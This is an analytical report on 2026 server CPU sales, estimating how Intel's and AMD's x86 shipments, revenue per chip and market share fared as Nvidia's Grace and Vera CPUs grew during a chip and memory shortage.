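Intel and AMD both made far more revenue from server CPUs in 2026 than in 2025. Intel's data center division took in more in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. But Nvidia's CPU sales were growing faster, so Intel's and AMD's share of spending on server CPUs almost certainly fell.

It is hard to tell from these results how many customers Nvidia won, because Intel and AMD couldn't make enough chips to fill their orders. If a customer switched to Nvidia, Intel or AMD could sell the same chips to another customer who was waiting.

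### Which results count only CPUs?

Intel's data center and AI (DCAI) revenue grew faster in each of the first three quarters of 2026. It was $5.1 billion in the first quarter, up 22% from a year earlier (Converge Digest, *Intel Q1 2026*), and $6.3 billion in the second, up 59% (Futurum Research, *Intel Q2 FY 2026*, 2026). Intel reported $7.3 billion for the third quarter, up 78%. The three quarters total $18.7 billion, compared with about $17 billion for all of 2025.

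Most of this money comes from Xeon, but DCAI also sells chips that Intel designs for particular customers. Martin reports that revenue from these custom chips more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, so CPU sales probably grew by slightly less than 78%.

AMD's data center revenue is a worse measure of CPU sales because it includes GPUs. It reached $8.55 billion in the third quarter, up 97% from a year earlier and 27% from the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. Some of the increase came from a new GPU that AMD began shipping in volume in the third quarter.

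Kovar reports that Lisa Su told analysts AMD's server sales to cloud companies and to ordinary businesses each more than doubled from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026. AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. The Next Platform's estimate for 2025 averages about $2.3 billion of EPYC sales a quarter. If the third quarter of 2025 was close to that average, AMD sold around $5 billion of server CPUs in the same quarter of 2026, a little over half of its data center revenue.

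According to Asianet Newsable, Su expects server revenue to double again in 2027 and AI revenue, which is mostly from GPUs, to grow faster than AMD had projected three months earlier. For the fourth quarter of 2026, AMD forecasts total revenue of about $17 billion and Intel forecasts $15 billion to $16 billion, so AMD would pass Intel for the first time. GPUs are raising AMD's total and weak PC sales are lowering Intel's, so this doesn't mean that EPYC is outselling Xeon.

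### Two ways to count x86 shipments

Intel and AMD shipped 8.13 million server CPUs in the third quarter, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year* (2026). That was up from 7.83 million in the second quarter and 23% more than the 6.59 million shipped a year earlier. Mercury Research put the annual growth at a little over 20%, the fastest in nearly five years.

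News reports often combine Jon Peddie's chip count with Mercury's market shares, although Jon Peddie puts AMD's share of units at 34.1% and Mercury puts it at 35.5%. According to TechRadar's *Intel claims CPU top spot for the first time*, the two firms also use different definitions, so any calculation that mixes their figures is only approximate.

Mercury put AMD's share of all x86 server CPUs at 35.5% in the third quarter, up from 27.8% a year earlier, and at 46.8% if Intel's networking and storage processors are excluded. Mercury's Dean McCarron says the narrower figure avoids "accounting issues around other products", according to Lilly. It is also better for judging Vera, which competes with EPYC and Xeon SP, not with networking and storage processors.

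The two shares together give a rough idea of how each product line grew. Tom's Hardware reports that AMD gained only 0.4 percentage points on the narrower measure in the third quarter, after averaging about 3 points a quarter over the previous three. AMD's share on that measure was therefore about 37.4% a year earlier. The table sets all x86 server CPUs in the third quarter of 2025 at 100. It assumes that the total grew by 20% and that nearly all of AMD's server chips are EPYCs.

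| Chips shipped | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD's EPYC | 27.8 | 42.6 | +53% |
| Intel's Xeon SP | 46.5 | 48.4 | +4% |
| Intel's other server chips | 25.7 | 29.0 | +13% |
| Total | 100 | 120 | +20% |

The 4% growth figure for Xeon SP is the least certain number here. It depends on AMD's average gain of "about 3 points", and because that average is rounded, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 2% to a rise of about 11%. Even at the top of that range, Intel's main server line grew much more slowly than AMD's.

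### How much of the growth was price?

Intel's server revenue rose by 78% in the third quarter, but it shipped only about 7% more chips. That 7% follows from a 20% rise in total x86 server CPU shipments and a fall in Intel's share from 72.2% to 64.5% (1.2 × 64.5 ÷ 72.2 = 1.07). DCAI's revenue per chip shipped therefore rose by about 66% (1.78 ÷ 1.07 = 1.66). The next table repeats this calculation for every quarter, using Mercury's broader count.

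| Change on a year earlier, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All x86 server CPUs shipped | +10% | +20% | +20% |
| AMD's chips | +34% | +52% | +53% |
| Intel's chips | +1% | +8% | +7% |
| Intel's DCAI revenue | +22% | +59% | +78% |
| DCAI revenue per Intel chip | +21% | +47% | +66% |

Two other reports support the method. For the first quarter, HotHardware's *AMD Hits Record X86 CPU Market Share As Intel Supply Stalls* quotes Mercury's finding that Intel's server shipments were "relatively flat". For the second quarter, Futurum Research reports that Intel's server volume rose 9% and its average selling price rose 48%, almost exactly what the market shares imply. Futurum wrote its article with AI assistance, but the two increases together imply 61% revenue growth, close to the 59% that Intel reported.

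The third-quarter estimate is less certain. If the market grew by 23%, as Jon Peddie estimates, instead of Mercury's 20%, Intel's shipments rose by about 10% and its revenue per chip by about 62%. Revenue from custom chips also inflates the result. If it grew from $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion, for example, CPU revenue per chip rose by 63% instead of 66%. DCAI's revenue also may not cover the same chips as Mercury's count. None of this changes the main finding, because selling 7% more chips at the previous year's average revenue per chip would have added only about $0.3 billion to Intel's quarterly revenue, which rose by $3.2 billion.

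AMD's growth was split more evenly between higher chip volume and higher revenue per chip. Its server sales more than doubled on 53% more chips, so revenue per chip rose by somewhat more than 31%.

Revenue per chip can rise even if prices stay the same. If Intel sells two $1,000 chips one year, and a $1,000 chip and a $2,000 chip the next, its average revenue per chip rises by 50%. Futurum attributes Intel's second-quarter increase to this kind of shift toward premium products. But Intel was also charging more. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, cited both product mix and "pricing actions" in explaining the first-quarter results, according to MarketBeat.

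DCAI's profits suggest that product mix and price both contributed to its revenue growth in the third quarter. Its operating margin rose from 23.4% to 41.5% in a year, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter*. Revenue rose from $4.1 billion to $7.3 billion over the same period, so costs rose by about 36%. Costs rose much faster than the number of chips, which fits a shift to larger chips that cost more to make. But revenue rose twice as fast as costs, which fits higher prices. These figures aren't enough to separate the two effects, because premium chips usually have higher margins and Intel was also making its chips more cheaply.

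Only server chips saw an increase this large. According to TechRadar, Intel's quarterly filing shows that the average price of its PC chips rose 9% while PC volumes fell 14%. If Intel had simply been passing on higher costs across the company, PC prices should have risen more.

Intel's server revenue is therefore more fragile than it looks from the 78% figure. If revenue per chip had stayed the same as a year earlier, third-quarter server revenue would have been about $4.4 billion. Revenue per chip is unlikely to fall all the way back, because customers who need chips with many cores will keep buying them. But the part of the increase that comes from scarcity could disappear once supply catches up.

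### Market growth or displacement?

x86 sales should rise if AI is enlarging the CPU market for everyone, but if Nvidia is displacing x86, they should fall or at least grow more slowly than total server CPU sales.

The evidence supports the growth explanation. Shipments of x86 server CPUs rose throughout 2026, and faster after the first quarter. Revenue per chip also rose, whereas suppliers that are losing orders usually have to cut prices. AMD's data center operating margin rose from 25% to 34% in the year to the third quarter, though its GPUs contributed to that.

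Futurum Research reports that hyperscalers, which can leave x86 most easily, drove most of Intel's record server growth in the second quarter. Intel told investors in July that demand from ordinary businesses had sped up too. Some of AMD's cloud customers were adding EPYC servers specifically for AI agents, the work Nvidia designed Vera to do.

Agents may not explain all of this growth. Jon Peddie Research notes that the ratio of GPUs to CPUs increased in cloud inference, where companies run finished models for users. AMD and Nvidia expect agents to lower this ratio toward one CPU per GPU, but that had not yet happened in cloud inference. CPU sales can still grow quickly when GPU sales grow faster.

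x86 chips were already losing share of server shipments to Arm before Vera shipped. Arm server shipments grew much faster than x86 shipments in the first quarter, and Techzine names Nvidia's Grace CPU as a major cause.

Both explanations can be right, since a company can sell more while its share of spending falls. The next table estimates how far Intel's and AMD's share fell in 2026. It rests on these assumptions:

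- About $15.5 billion of Intel's DCAI revenue in 2025 came from CPUs, and $25 billion of the $27.1 billion projected for 2026 will.
- AMD's server CPU sales grow by about 85% from $9.5 billion. They more than doubled in the third quarter, but AMD's shipments grew more slowly early in the year.
- Nvidia sold about 1.5 million CPUs in 2025, as UBS estimates, at an average of $2,500.
- In 2026 Nvidia either reaches its $20 billion forecast or earns only half of what it still needed in the second half of its financial year.

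| Server CPU revenue | 2025 | 2026, if Nvidia reaches its forecast | 2026, if Nvidia falls well short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel | $15.5 billion | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| AMD | $9.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Nvidia | $3.7 billion | $20 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Total | $28.7 billion | $62.5 billion | $55 billion |
| Intel's and AMD's share | 87% | 68% | 77% |

On these numbers, Intel's and AMD's combined sales grow by 70% while their share of spending drops by 10 to 19 percentage points. AMD's share would fall from 33% to 28% if Nvidia reaches its forecast, even though AMD is gaining quickly on Intel.

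AMD's sales are the least certain of the x86 figures. Tom's Hardware's *AMD reaches 46% of server x86 CPU revenue* reports Mercury's estimate that AMD took 46.2% of x86 server revenue in the first quarter. Combined with Intel's results, that share implies about $4 billion of EPYC sales in the quarter, so AMD could finish the year nearer $20 billion. This would raise the x86 share in the middle column only from 68% to 69%. The table also leaves out the CPUs that Amazon, Google and Microsoft make for themselves. Including them would lower the x86 share in both years.

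Nvidia's revenue figures overstate how much business it took from Intel and AMD. If the two had kept 87% of a $62.5 billion market, they would have earned about $12 billion more. But Nvidia's GPU systems use roughly twice as many CPUs as the x86 alternative, at a higher price. The systems UBS forecasts for 2026 would otherwise have needed about 1.8 million x86 host chips, worth $4.5 billion at $2,500 each. Standalone Veras might add $5 billion if every dollar spent on them would otherwise have gone to Xeon or EPYC, which is unlikely. A generous estimate of the orders Intel and AMD missed is therefore a little under $10 billion, assuming they could have made the chips.

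### What did Intel lose to AMD?

Intel lost more chip sales to AMD than to Nvidia. If Intel had kept its 72.2% share of x86 server CPUs, it would have shipped about 5.9 million of the 8.13 million chips in the third quarter. It shipped about 5.2 million, more than 600,000 fewer. By comparison, UBS estimated that the number of x86 hosts in servers with Nvidia GPUs fell by 460,000 in all of 2025, and it forecast a small rise in 2026.

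Mercury's x86 market shares can't directly show sales lost to Nvidia, because the total excludes Grace and Vera. An order that Intel lost to Nvidia could even look like a gain for AMD, since the x86 market would shrink slightly and AMD's share of it would rise without AMD selling any more chips. This can't explain much of AMD's gain, however, because AMD's shipments grew by about a million chips in a year. AMD also added dozens of first-time business customers in the third quarter, in fields such as banking, retail and healthcare.

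Intel's shortage probably gave AMD part of that gain. In the first quarter, Intel's server shipments barely changed while AMD's rose by about a third. In the third quarter, Intel seems to have shipped substantially more Xeon SPs, and AMD's progress on the narrower measure almost stopped. One quarter isn't much evidence, but it suggests that some EPYC buyers would have taken a Xeon if Intel had been able to supply one.

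### Did the shortage hide lost orders?

During a shortage, Intel and AMD can lose customers to Nvidia without selling fewer CPUs. Suppose customers want 120 Xeons and Intel can make only 100. If Nvidia persuades the buyers of 15 to take Vera instead, Intel still sells 100. The loss appears only later, when Intel can make 120 but finds buyers for only 105. Strong x86 sales in 2026 therefore don't rule out that Nvidia was winning customers.

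Intel was short of chips all year. Zinsner said first-quarter revenue "would have been meaningfully higher" if supply had kept up with demand. In October, Lip-Bu Tan blamed raw material shortages and a factory shutdown in Israel for holding back data center sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *INTC Stock Tumbles After-Hours After Q3 PC Slump*. But the explosion at that plant happened on October 14, after the third quarter ended on September 26, so it could not have reduced third-quarter sales, though it may have reduced sales in the fourth.

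Intel is short of both wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, and substrates, the small boards that connect a chip to a server. Zinsner explains in Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs* that more wafers alone would not solve the problem.

AMD's shortage seems to have been milder. Su told analysts that demand exceeded supply, according to Arab48's *مبيعات مراكز البيانات تقفز 97% وتدفع نمو إيرادات "إيه إم دي* (2026). But Dominic Daninger, an engineering executive at the custom-system builder Nor-Tech, found AMD's server processors readily available. His bigger problem was memory, especially the 32-gigabyte modules that suit many of his servers. Nor-Tech uses chips from all three companies but is a small buyer, and a hyperscaler that wants hundreds of thousands of EPYCs may well have to wait.

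Daninger's experience makes it less likely that the shortage drove many ordinary companies to Vera. A company that can't get a Xeon can buy an EPYC, which runs the same programs. Switching to Vera means moving those programs to Arm, and Nvidia was short of supply too.

The memory shortage could help Nvidia. Server makers can't ship servers without memory, even if they have plenty of CPUs, and Nvidia has made huge long-term purchases of it. If Nvidia can deliver complete racks while others wait for memory modules, some buyers may choose Vera for that reason. There is no direct evidence that this has happened on any scale.

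Intel's prices are some evidence against large hidden losses. If Vera had taken many of the customers waiting for Xeons, Intel should have found it harder to sell more chips at high prices. But from the second quarter to the third, DCAI's revenue rose by 17% while Intel's shipments rose by only about 2%, so revenue per chip rose by roughly 14%. Custom chips may explain part of that increase. Intel also signed long-term agreements with some customers, who would have had less reason to commit if they expected to move to Vera soon.

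Timing is the strongest reason to doubt that Vera had taken many sales from Intel and AMD by September. Nvidia delivered the first Vera systems in May and began production shipments of Vera Rubin only in August. If standalone chips bring Nvidia about $5 billion in fiscal 2027, at $5,000 each, that would be a million Veras, most of them delivered after September. Intel and AMD were shipping about 8 million server CPUs every quarter. For most of the period these results cover, Nvidia's effect on x86 came almost entirely from Grace and other host CPUs in its GPU systems.

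### The shortage continues as Vera arrives

The first half of 2027 should be a much harder test for Intel. The company expects its supply problems to remain particularly severe then, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel is expanding a factory in Ireland to make more Xeons, but the new capacity won't be ready until the end of 2027 unless it can speed up the work. In Oregon, it is converting equipment meant for PC chips to the process it uses for Granite Rapids, and expects production to start in the second half of the year. About 40% more substrate capacity should become available around the same time.

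Nvidia's air-cooled Vera RTX Pro servers should go on sale in the same half-year, while Xeons are still scarce. Some companies that can't get Xeons will port enough software to stay on Arm after the shortage ends, so Intel could lose them permanently.

AMD is likely to take many of the others. If its server sales double from $17.5 billion, they will reach $35 billion in 2027. Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, which would bring it to over $40 billion if it reaches $20 billion in fiscal 2027. Even if Intel's sales stayed at the $25 billion assumed for 2026, x86 sales would rise by about 40% to $60 billion, but their share of the three companies' total would fall to 60% or less.
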